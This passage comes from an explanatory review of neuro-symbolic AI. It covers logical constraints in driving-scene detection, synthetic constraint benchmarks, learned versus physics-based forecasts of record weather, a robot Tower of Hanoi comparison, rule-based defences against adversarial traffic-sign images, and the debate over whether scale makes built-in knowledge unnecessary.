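| Model | No rules | Penalty: product | Penalty: Gödel | Penalty: Łukasiewicz | Correction: fewest changes | Correction: by precision | Correction: by precision and confidence | Both: product | Both: Gödel | Both: Łukasiewicz |
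|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 | 27.90 | 27.97 | 27.57 | 27.41 | 27.67 | 27.69 | 27.90 | 28.16 | 27.86 |
| I3D | 30.12 | 30.79 | 29.98 | 31.03 | 29.86 | 30.15 | 30.15 | 30.77 | 30.02 | 31.21 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 30.67 | 29.57 | 31.78 | 30.56 | 30.78 | 30.78 | 30.79 | 29.83 | 31.81 |
| RCLSTM | 30.49 | 30.48 | 30.88 | 31.63 | 30.09 | 30.51 | 30.51 | 30.50 | 30.90 | 31.65 |
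| RCN | 29.64 | 30.31 | 30.24 | 31.02 | 29.39 | 29.80 | 29.82 | 30.34 | 30.28 | 31.02 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.54 | 28.91 | 28.47 | 28.51 | 28.86 | 28.86 | 28.67 | 28.98 | 28.56 |
| Average rank | 7.1 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

At the stricter threshold of 0.75, all scores are lower:

| Model | No rules | Penalty: product | Penalty: Gödel | Penalty: Łukasiewicz | Correction: fewest changes | Correction: by precision | Correction: by precision and confidence | Both: product | Both: Gödel | Both: Łukasiewicz |
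|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 12.66 | 13.04 | 12.90 | 12.30 | 12.62 | 12.72 | 12.72 | 13.05 | 13.01 | 12.55 |
| I3D | 16.29 | 16.47 | 16.19 | 16.32 | 16.22 | 16.31 | 16.31 | 16.48 | 16.20 | 16.42 |
| RCGRU | 15.98 | 16.57 | 15.39 | 17.26 | 15.97 | 16.02 | 16.03 | 16.63 | 15.63 | 17.27 |
| RCLSTM | 16.64 | 16.14 | 15.65 | 16.34 | 16.38 | 16.69 | 16.66 | 16.15 | 15.67 | 16.39 |
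| RCN | 15.82 | 16.57 | 16.17 | 17.25 | 15.73 | 15.87 | 15.89 | 16.56 | 16.19 | 17.26 |
| SlowFast | 14.40 | 14.84 | 15.38 | 13.80 | 14.33 | 14.47 | 14.47 | 14.94 | 15.42 | 13.84 |
| Average rank | 6.7 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 4.5 |

The best system overall was RCGRU with the Łukasiewicz penalty and a correction. It satisfied every requirement and raised average precision from 30.78 to 31.81, and from 15.98 to 17.27 at the stricter threshold. The penalty alone reached 31.78 and 17.26, so it accounted for nearly all of the gain in precision. The penalties hardly reduced the number of violations, however, and full compliance came from the correction. Average precision is computed separately for each label, so a box can score well on "pedestrian" even if its other labels contradict each other. On the Warcraft maps, by contrast, correcting the output produced nearly all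 of the accuracy gain, because an invalid path can never be optimal.

The best row overstates the gain a designer could expect. A designer who had chosen the same combination in advance for all six models would have gained 0.8 points on average, or 0.3 at the stricter threshold. The table also reports the best of three penalty weights and the best of nine cut-offs for each method, while the results for the models without rules involved no such selection.

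### How a correction can hide a pedestrian

Correcting the outputs with the fewest possible label changes lowered every model's score at both thresholds. The requirements suggest one reason. Suppose a model gives a box 0.45 for "pedestrian", 0.40 for "crossing" and 0.35 for "junction", with a cut-off of 0.5. No label reaches the cut-off, so the solver has to add some. A pedestrian needs an agent label, an action and a location, which takes three changes. The requirements don't call for a traffic light to have a location or a colour, so adding "traffic light" takes only one. The solver therefore labels the box a traffic light, even though the model gave "pedestrian" a score just below the cut-off.

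Taking confidence into account doesn't necessarily help. If the model is equally good at all labels and gives "traffic light" a confidence of 0.01, the three changes have a total penalty of 0.55 + 0.60 + 0.65 = 1.80, while changing "traffic light" has a penalty of 0.99.

Contradictions between colours raise a similar problem. If a light is red but the model gives "red" 0.6 and "green" 0.7, the smaller change is to remove "red". The result satisfies the requirements, but it is more dangerous than the contradiction, which the car's software could have treated as a warning.

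Average precision can't show whether such errors became rarer. It gives "parking" the same weight as "pedestrian" and "red". A gain of 1.03 points over 41 labels could mean that every label improved by about one point, or that one label improved by 42 points while the rest stayed the same. Results on pedestrians could even have got worse. To show a safety benefit, an evaluation would have to count specific mistakes, such as red lights reported as green, before and after the correction.

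### Fewer labels

Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, trained RCGRU on ROAD-R with only part of the labels. They first had to reduce the memory needed to compute the penalty. Such a model scores tens of thousands of candidate boxes per frame, and evaluating every requirement on every box in the usual way would have needed an estimated 100 GiB or more. Most requirements mention only two labels, so their program skips the other labels and needs less than 25 GiB.

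| Penalty | 10% of labels | 20% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.49 | 26.81 | 31.56 | 33.57 | 33.39 |
| Gödel | 26.34 | 30.76 | 32.71 | 34.39 | 32.16 |
| Łukasiewicz | 26.24 | 29.13 | 34.07 | 33.89 | 34.42 |
| Product | 24.53 | 26.96 | 31.66 | 34.06 | 33.34 |

With 10% of the labels, the model trained with the Gödel penalty scored almost as well as the plain model did with 20%. With all the labels, the penalty lowered the score by 1.23 points. These scores are probably somewhat too high, because they were measured on the validation videos at the training stage that scored best. The Gödel model's score also fell by more than two points when its labels increased from 75% to 100%. The 100% setting used a different training schedule, but a drop that large still suggests that one-point differences mean little.

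With the product penalty, adding another 10% of the videos without labels raised the best score at this level to 27.24. This worked only when training began without the penalty or the unlabelled videos and both were added later. Stoian and colleagues did not test the delayed start without the extra videos, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from each.

A competition at the NeurIPS conference gave outside teams the same problem. One task provided only some of the labels, and the other required predictions that satisfied all the requirements (NeurIPS, *ROAD-R 2023*, 2023). The MWIT team came first in one task and third in the other (ROAD-R, list of winners). *MOD-CL* (Moriyama, Inoue and colleagues, 2024) describes the team's system, which is based on the object detector YOLOv8.

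With few labels, the new detector raised mean average precision from the organisers' 0.18 to 0.263. Adding two more networks, one of which learned from the requirements on unlabelled frames, raised it only to 0.266. The requirements helped more in the other task, where the measure was F1 and a solver corrected every answer. A product penalty raised F1 from 0.54 to 0.61, mostly by increasing recall, the share of true labels found, from 0.44 to 0.54. One would expect this if the penalty mainly taught the model to fill in missing labels.

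Moriyama and colleagues also noticed that penalizing empty label sets, which violate the requirements, could teach the model to detect objects everywhere. Partly for this reason, they applied the penalty only to boxes where at least one label scored above 0.5.

### Requirements that correct the data

In a later driving dataset, the requirements helped correct the labels before any training. Khan, Teeti and colleagues (2024) labelled 198,000 frames from several American cities for *ROAD-Waymo* and wrote 251 requirements. A program checked the human annotations against these requirements and returned each violation to the annotators. After four rounds no violations remained, and the annotators had corrected 6,276 annotations of tracked objects, roughly one for every nine of the about 54,000 tracked objects in the dataset.

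ROAD-R had dropped the rule that nothing moves towards the car and away from it at the same time, because some labels broke it. Khan and colleagues kept the rule and corrected the labels. This avoids most of the risks of automatic correction, since a person looks at the video and decides which label was wrong. However, it finds only contradictions, so it would miss a red light labelled "green", which breaks no requirement.

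### When constraint layers help

Each real dataset comes with one set of rules, so it can't be used to measure how the benefit depends on the rules. In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) describe a program that generates random rules and data that obey them. The rules are lists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and more clauses per output leave fewer allowed combinations. A neural network produces an output for each random input, and if the output breaks the rules, a solver can replace it with the nearest one that obeys them.

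The experiments compared a plain network with three alternatives. The first corrected the plain network's answer after training, using a solver to find the nearest output that satisfies the rules. The second used CCN+, which clamps the outputs one after another, both during and after training. The third was a sequence model, which predicts each output from the previous ones and is not given the rules. The table shows the change in the share of entirely correct answers, in percentage points.

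| Clauses per output | Plain network: answers breaking rules | CCN+ | Solver | Sequence model | Sequence model: answers breaking rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5% | +1.0 | +3.9 | +7.5 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 0.0 | +2.9 | +6.2 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 4.0% | −1.6 | +1.6 | +3.1 | 0.0% |

The benefit was greatest at two clauses per output, where the plain network did worst. With fewer clauses, the rules exclude few answers, and with many more, they leave so few that the network can learn them from examples.

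The amount of training data mattered too. With two clauses per output, the gains were as follows:

| Training examples | CCN+ | Solver | Sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +0.8 | +5.3 | +8.4 |
| 400 | 0.0 | +6.1 | +9.4 |
| 4,000 | −0.6 | +2.9 | +6.1 |
| 8,000 | −0.9 | +2.4 | +4.8 |
| 16,000 | −1.3 | +1.7 | +3.9 |

Most of the CCN+ differences are within the statistical error, but the drop with 16,000 examples is about twice that error. If the drop is real, it must come from training with the layer in place. All the data satisfy the rules, so adding the layer to an already trained network could not have caused it, as explained earlier.

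The sequence model's better results show that a stronger model can learn much of what the rules contain, as ELMo did with the "but" rule. The sequence model does not guarantee that its outputs follow the rules, but a solver could correct its few remaining violations, which Buleshnyi and colleagues propose as the next step.

The researchers tested the Disjunctive Refinement Layer (DRL) on continuous outputs. DRL is a constraint layer developed for generators of artificial tables, such as patient or taxi records. With two clauses per output, it increased the average error by about 38% compared with the plain network, while the solver reduced it by about 3%. With three or more clauses, preparing the layer took so long that the researchers stopped it. Like the clamped taxi trips described earlier, the layer's outputs satisfied every rule but could be far from realistic. However, this test measured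 prediction, and the layer might do better in a generator that only has to produce plausible records.

### Accuracy gained and violations removed

When a solver or layer corrects the answers of a trained network, every gain in entirely correct answers must come from answers that broke a rule. Dividing the gain by the share of answers that broke a rule gives the fraction of them that the correction made right. The synthetic figures are approximate because the researchers chose the best network size separately for each method. The Warcraft rows use the earlier results for CASPER added after training.

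| Task | Answers breaking a rule | Gain in correct answers | Violations that became correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 2 clauses per output | 10.5% | 3.9 points | 37% |
| Synthetic, 3 clauses | 8.7% | 2.9 points | 33% |
| Synthetic, 4 clauses | 4.0% | 1.6 points | 40% |
| Warcraft, 12×12 | 37.5% | 18.6 points | 50% |
| Warcraft, 30×30 | 93.6% | 6.4 points | 7% |

In every case, at least half of the corrected answers were still wrong, and on the large maps nearly all of them were.

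ROAD-R's average precision doesn't allow the same calculation, but the contrast between the gains in compliance and precision is even greater. At least 92% of the plain RCGRU model's predictions broke a requirement, and correction reduced this to zero. Correction alone left precision unchanged at 30.78 at the looser threshold and raised it by 0.05 points at the stricter one. Adding the penalty brought the gains to 1.03 and 1.29 points. An unknown part of the rise in compliance came from the solver filling in missing labels.

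## Rare, extreme and unfamiliar inputs

A network learns common situations from thousands of examples but rare ones from only a handful. A rule doesn't depend on examples, so it seems most useful where they are scarce. This argument assumes that the rule is true in rare cases as well as common ones, that the model applies it in the rare cases, and that the rule determines the answer.

A rule helps with an unusual input if it still holds, the model applies it and it excludes wrong answers, and each of these conditions needs its own evidence. People often derive rules from ordinary cases, so the rules need to be checked in unusual ones. "Stop signs are octagonal" is still true in a snowstorm, but snow can hide the corners. Whether the model applies the rule depends on the method. A training penalty doesn't enforce the rule after training, and a constraint layer still relies on a network that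 may misclassify an unfamiliar image. Some rules also exclude much more than others. "If there is a pedestrian, stop" leaves one action, while "a light is not both red and green" leaves three of the four combinations of red and green being on or off.

The most direct test compares the same network with and without the rule and reports accuracy on the rare cases separately. Overall accuracy can hide the effect. If rare cases make up 1% of a test set and a rule raises accuracy on them from 40% to 70%, overall accuracy rises by only 0.3 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from the variation between training runs. Accuracy on a small group is also hard to measure, since with 20 rare examples each one changes the result by 5 percentage points.

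### Classes with few or no labels

Most of the experiments described so far don't report rare cases separately. ROAD-R and the blood-cell test by Pal and Li both give averages over all classes, so neither shows whether results improved for the rarest classes.

The missing-digit test by Takemura and Inoue comes closer. Their rule was true and contained enough information to identify the unlabelled 6s, but some methods recognised nearly all of them and others none. The difference therefore came from how each method used the rule. However, the test covers missing labels, so it doesn't show what happens when the images themselves are rare.

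The case for rules is stronger for new combinations of familiar parts, provided the network recognises the parts. The rules of addition hold for every pair of digits, including pairs that never occurred in training. With prototypes, DeepProbLog classified 97% of digits correctly, so it should get both digits right in about 94% of new pairs if its errors are independent. Without concept labels, it misclassified most digits, and the rules of addition can't correct those errors.

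### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting is a much larger test of extremes. Physics-based forecasts solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, which apply to a record heatwave as much as to an ordinary day. Most learned models contain none of these equations and predict the weather from patterns in decades of past data. Comparing the two means comparing whole forecasting systems, so it can't isolate the effect of the equations the way adding a rule to one network would.

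In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three learned models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF. For each calendar month and each of 244,450 land grid cells, they took the most extreme value between 1979 and 2017 as the record. In 2020 they found 162,751 new heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave can count many times because it may set records in many cells.

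The learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all weather, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), especially short ones. The learned models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin above the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation, whereas physical principles allow HRES to forecast beyond the range of past weather. They expected similar difficulties in learned models that forecast probabilities, since those models train on the same history.

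Several later papers object that this comparison scored forecasts only on days when a record occurred, which rewards forecasts that run too hot. The learned models were mostly trained to minimise squared error, and the forecast with the lowest squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 °C and the available information fits ten equally likely outcomes, nine of 38 °C and one of 42 °C. The average is 38.4 °C, so even a perfect model of this kind would not predict a record. On record days, a forecaster who always predicts 42 °C has no error, while the average is 3.6 °C too low. Over all ten outcomes, however, the mean squared error is 14.4 for always predicting 42 °C and 1.44 for predicting the average.

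Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem and also counted false alarms. HRES still offered a better trade-off between false alarms and missed records than the learned models. But the result depends on the measure. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the original study, tested HRES and three learned models on the records of 2022. HRES tended to win when only observed records counted, while the learned models generally won under scores that also penalise false alarms. Most of the learned models' penalty came from missed records, and most of HRES's came from false alarms. One of the scores can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss.

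Averaging explains why the learned models predict too few records, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records that occurred. If HRES forecast one of the ten outcomes at random, its mean squared error on a record day would be 14.4, compared with 13.0 for forecasting their average. So HRES must have had better information or predicted extremes too readily. The false alarms are some evidence for the second explanation. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) also found that, after the same statistical recalibration of every model, the learned ones had greater potential accuracy on record-breaking events.

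### Forecasts that give probabilities

A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. If 5 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the forecast probability of a new record is 10%. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They also tested the physics-based ensemble after a standard statistical correction.

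| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Records observed per record forecast | Improvement in predicting records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen (learned) | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 9–17% | about 0.97 | 24% |

The first column of figures covers all lead times, and the other two cover only forecasts three days ahead. In the middle column, 1 is ideal. The last column is based on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 otherwise).

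The physics-based ensemble missed about two in five records entirely. Its equations hold in record heat, but a forecast also depends on the starting conditions and on approximations of processes near the ground. The correction removed most of the complete misses, but the corrected ensemble predicted too many records. The learned ensembles did better overall, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues had expected.

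*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds further beyond the old records and compared four learned ensembles with the physics-based one, also over land in 2022. The learned ensembles forecast heat and cold better at almost every lead time and margin above or below the record. Their advantage on heat grew with the margin, the opposite of what we would expect if they could not extrapolate. Their advantage on wind shrank as the margin and the lead time increased.

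Part of the learned ensembles' growing advantage on heat arose because the physics-based ensemble predicted too many records with large margins, but Wessel and colleagues found that the same physics-based system predicted too few records. The studies used different thresholds, grid sizes and main reference data, any of which could contribute to the difference. The reference data matter because a gridded weather "observation" is an estimate that combines measurements with a model. Van Velthoven and colleagues show that changing only this reference can reverse the ranking of earlier, single-valued forecasts. Wessel and colleagues also checked their results against weather station data, which supported the learned ensembles' advantage on heat.

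### Cyclones and hybrid models

Results are more mixed for tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested learned ensembles on 178 storms with winds of at least 64 knots, measuring how much probability each ensemble gave to a storm's actual positions. On the 41 storms from 2025 that had enough usable forecasts, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, beat the physics-based ensemble in about 90% of cases, and GenCast, another learned model, beat it in 78%. In an earlier comparison on 106 storms from 2021 to 2023, GenCast beat the physics-based ensemble on 68% and a third model, FourCastNet 3, beat it on 58%.

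The learned models FGN and GenCast both placed the strongest winds more accurately than the physics-based ensemble but underestimated their speed at short and intermediate lead times. The physics-based ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed below 10%. The learned models probably underestimated wind speed because they trained mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that underestimates peak winds in cyclones. Further training on ECMWF's operational data didn't remove the error. The learned forecasts are therefore better for deciding where to evacuate, but a forecast of wind damage based on them could be too low.

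The learned models also reproduced some physics without being given a rule. In strong cyclones, high winds occur with low central pressure. FGN's training scores each variable at each location separately, so it never rewards this relationship directly. But once Chalumeau and colleagues removed the separate errors in wind and pressure, the relationship between the two matched the reference data.

Zhang and colleagues suggest hybrid models to combine learning with physical extrapolation. One such model, NeuralGCM, solves the equations for large-scale motion and uses a network for other processes. *Advancing Seasonal Prediction of Tropical Cyclone Activity* (2025) ran it on 1990 to 2023 and found that its forecasts of yearly cyclone activity correlated significantly with observations in the North Atlantic and North Pacific. The model still had difficulty with intense storms despite including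 the equations.

Predicting seasonal totals is also a different test from predicting a record on a particular day. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) says that NeuralGCM's behaviour under lasting conditions outside its training data is largely unexplored, and sets up experiments that include uniformly warmer oceans. Hybrids would need good results on record-breaking weather before their physical part could count as an advantage in predicting it, especially now that purely learned ensembles do well on heat.

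### A robot and the Tower of Hanoi

Longer tasks put familiar steps into sequences that a network has never seen. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack from one place to another, one piece at a time, and may never put a larger piece on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 7 moves with three pieces and 15 with four.

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared a neuro-symbolic system with π0 on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, using a simulated robot arm and blocks. π0 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. One version of π0 received only the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi", while the other received a correct plan, one step at a time.

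The neuro-symbolic system used a conventional planner but learned the rules of the puzzle from 50 demonstrations of moving a single block. People labelled the transitions between situations, and a solver used these labels to work out a set of symbolic actions, including when each action is possible and what it changes. For each puzzle, the user specified the start and the goal, the planner computed the moves, and small networks carried them out. A separate object detector located the blocks. The system therefore had much more built-in structure than π0 but fewer demonstrations. Duggan and colleagues trained π0 on 300, half of them complete three-block games.

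| Task | Neuro-symbolic system | π0 alone | π0 with correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99.0% | 87.0% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95.0% | 34.0% | 0.0% |
| Four blocks, not in training | 78.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the gap on three blocks could come from differences in handling the blocks rather than in reasoning. If each of π0's moves independently had an 87% chance of success, it would finish seven in a row 38% of the time, close to the 34% observed. The same calculation gives 93% for the neuro-symbolic system, which reached 95%. The moves were probably not independent, since many of π0's failures came early in the game. However, Duggan and colleagues also attribute its failures mainly to inaccurate movements.

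The version of π0 with a correct plan never finished a game, so planning wasn't the only problem. Duggan and colleagues had expected the plan to help. They suggest that training on a greater variety of commands made this version's movements less precise. They also left on a default setting meant for a different format of movement data, although they report that turning it off didn't change the overall pattern.

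The four-block puzzle is better evidence for symbolic structure. By the same calculation, π0 alone should have succeeded about 12% of the time, but it never succeeded. Both versions of π0 appeared to repeat the movements of the three-block game, where the first block goes to the right, although with four blocks it has to go to the middle. The planner only had to compute a longer sequence from the actions it already had. The neuro-symbolic system also trained in 34 minutes, compared with more than a day and a half for π0, and used about an eightieth of the energy.

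### Have newer models closed the gap?

The planning part of the gap was already narrower than the comparison with π0 suggests. Duggan and colleagues asked GPT-5 (2025) to plan from images and a description of the rules. Of its 50 plans, 84% were optimal and 16% invalid. Two much smaller models produced no valid plans. A conventional planner is still safer for a puzzle with exact rules, but a general model can now do much of the planning without one.

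Execution can improve a lot too. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise another VLA's success rate on LIBERO-Long, a set of long robot tasks, from 17.3% to 97.6%. The same training may not solve the four-block puzzle, which is a different benchmark, but the result shows that a low score from a VLA trained only on demonstrations is a poor guide to what the same kind of network can reach with further training.

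Symbolic systems have continued to do well on other tasks. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) uses a vision-language model to identify the relevant facts in a scene and a search program to plan the actions. This system completed between 90.3% and 99.5% of simulated household tasks, depending on the model and the test environment. The same kinds of model completed far fewer when they acted directly or reasoned in text. In the paper's tests, a small model with this structure was more reliable than a much larger one without it.

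*NS-VLA* (2026), which divides each instruction into a sequence of basic actions, succeeded in 60% of trials on a physical robot arm, compared with 40% for a different VLA, with 100 trials per system. Some of the gain may come from other differences between the two systems. NS-VLA still failed in 40% of trials, so most of the problem of physical execution remains unsolved.

### Traffic signs altered to mislead

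A change to an image that a person would hardly notice can make a network misclassify it. Rules can help if the change alters one output but leaves related ones intact. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on German traffic signs with a system called KEMLP. A main network classifies the sign, while separate detectors look for features such as its shape and content. Rules such as "a stop sign is octagonal" connect the detectors to the final answer.

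Each rule has a weight learned from data, so it can be overruled. The program scores each possible answer by adding the weights of the rules it satisfies, plus the main network's weight if the network outputs that answer. The probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to its score. Suppose the main network outputs "stop sign" with weight 2, the rule that stop signs are octagons has weight 3, and the shape detector finds no octagon. "Stop sign" gets e² ≈ 7.4 and "not a stop sign" gets e³ ≈ 20.1, so the probability of a stop sign is 0.27. If the detector finds an octagon, both answers satisfy the rule, and the probability is 0.88.

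The table shows accuracy for an ordinary network and for one trained on altered images, each with and without the rules and detectors. The pixel changes are deliberate, and larger numbers mean stronger changes. Fog and contrast are ordinary image corruptions.

| Images | Ordinary network | With rules | Trained on altered images | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.4% | 98.3% | 93.7% | 96.8% |
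| Pixel changes, size 8 | 43.1% | 71.8% | 71.8% | 81.6% |
| Pixel changes, size 32 | 3.6% | 26.1% | 13.0% | 30.6% |
| Fog | 76.2% | 78.1% | 59.1% | 67.4% |
| Changed contrast | 57.6% | 72.4% | 32.0% | 66.7% |

Adding the rules to the ordinary network worked as well against changes of size 8 as training a network on changes of that size, and combining the two worked better still. The rules also helped with changes in contrast, on which the specially trained network did worse than the ordinary one. Adding them raised accuracy on physically altered stop signs from 5% to 87.5%, but a defence designed for such alterations reached 90% without the rules and 100% with them. All the accuracies in the stop sign test are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests it used only about 40 images.

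The comparison adds detectors as well as rules, so the gain may come partly from having more networks. Gürel and colleagues also used different settings for the expected share of altered images in different kinds of test, although they report consistent gains across 46 kinds of alteration with the setting fixed.

A more important limit is that, in the tests that gave the attacker full access, the alterations targeted only the main network. Other tests targeted an imitation of the whole system. An attack on the main network and all the detectors, with full access to each, would be more demanding than either setup.

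The theory depends on the same point. In a simplified setting with n detectors of each of two kinds, Gürel and colleagues prove that accuracy is at least

1 − e^(−2n(α − ε)²),

where α is the rate at which a detector gives a correct signal and ε the rate at which it gives a false one. For α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the bound is 51% with one detector of each kind and 97% with five. The proof assumes that the detectors make errors independently. If one alteration, or one patch of dirt, misleads all of them at once, adding more detectors doesn't help.

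### Does scale make built-in knowledge unnecessary?

In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that make use of more computing power eventually overtake methods that rely on human knowledge. If he is right, rules are at best a temporary aid, and researchers would do better to build larger models and collect more data than to write rules.

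Several results fit his view. Better word representations improved results on film reviews more than the "A but B" rule did. Learned ensembles now forecast record heat better than a physics-based one, only months after a study concluded that learned models were structurally limited there. A VLA that had failed most long tasks rarely failed them after reinforcement learning, without a symbolic planner.

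In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Gary Marcus draws the opposite conclusion from the Hanoi study. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone, wants networks to recognise patterns and classical programs to plan and reason. He sees the robot results as a new case of an old weakness, in which networks solve small versions of a puzzle but fail on larger ones. The four-block result supports this view more than the three-block result, where π0 failed two thirds of the games on a puzzle it had trained on. Those failures came mainly from handling the blocks poorly. Marcus also points out that the neuro-symbolic system is purpose-built and that a general system would have to work out the structure it needs for each task.

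The strongest examples on both sides mix learning with built-in knowledge. The learned weather models contain no physical equations, but they train on ERA5, which a physics-based model helped to produce, and they usually start from an estimate of the current weather that also relies on such a model. Their success shows that a network can learn physical knowledge from data, but not that forecasting could do without that knowledge. The Hanoi system learned its symbolic actions from demonstrations, but its designers supplied a planner that can combine actions into sequences of any length.

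The balance between the two approaches therefore depends on the task. For a puzzle or a safety procedure with a few exact rules, writing the rules down takes little work, and a planner can apply them to cases of any size. For the atmosphere, people know the main equations but can solve them only approximately, so a learned model could do better. In both cases, a designer who expects larger models to make the rules unnecessary can test this by measuring accuracy on rare cases with and without the rules.

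### Cases that more data can't cover

More data can help when the rare case occurs regularly. If a traffic sign appears in one of every 10,000 images, collecting 100 examples takes about a million images, which is expensive but possible. A rule may still be cheaper, but collecting more data also works in this case.

Many weather records are rare only locally. In Zhang and colleagues' data, about one in 1,100 combinations of grid cell and time in 2020 set a heat record. A temperature that is unprecedented in one place may be common in another, and a model trained on the whole globe can learn from both places. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 well, perhaps because it resembled past extremes in other regions. They also cite a test in which an earlier learned model did much better on tropical cyclones when its training data included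 them. Good results on local records therefore don't guarantee good results on weather that has never occurred anywhere.

Events with hardly any precedent can be simulated. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) start from a real storm and use gradients to find small changes in its initial conditions that would have made it far more dangerous. They altered the initial conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until the simulated storm turned west towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. Its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's, which indicates a stronger storm. They suggest several uses for such simulations, including as training data.

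Training on simulated data is another way to supply prior knowledge, with the simulator in place of a written rule. If the simulator is wrong about extreme storms, the network will learn the error, and there may be no real storm to check it against. A rule for an event that has never happened has a similar weakness. A constraint layer can guarantee that the model follows the rule, but nobody can measure whether following it gives the right answer. Confidence in the rule has to come from the theory behind it and from how well that theory has predicted the most similar events that did occur.
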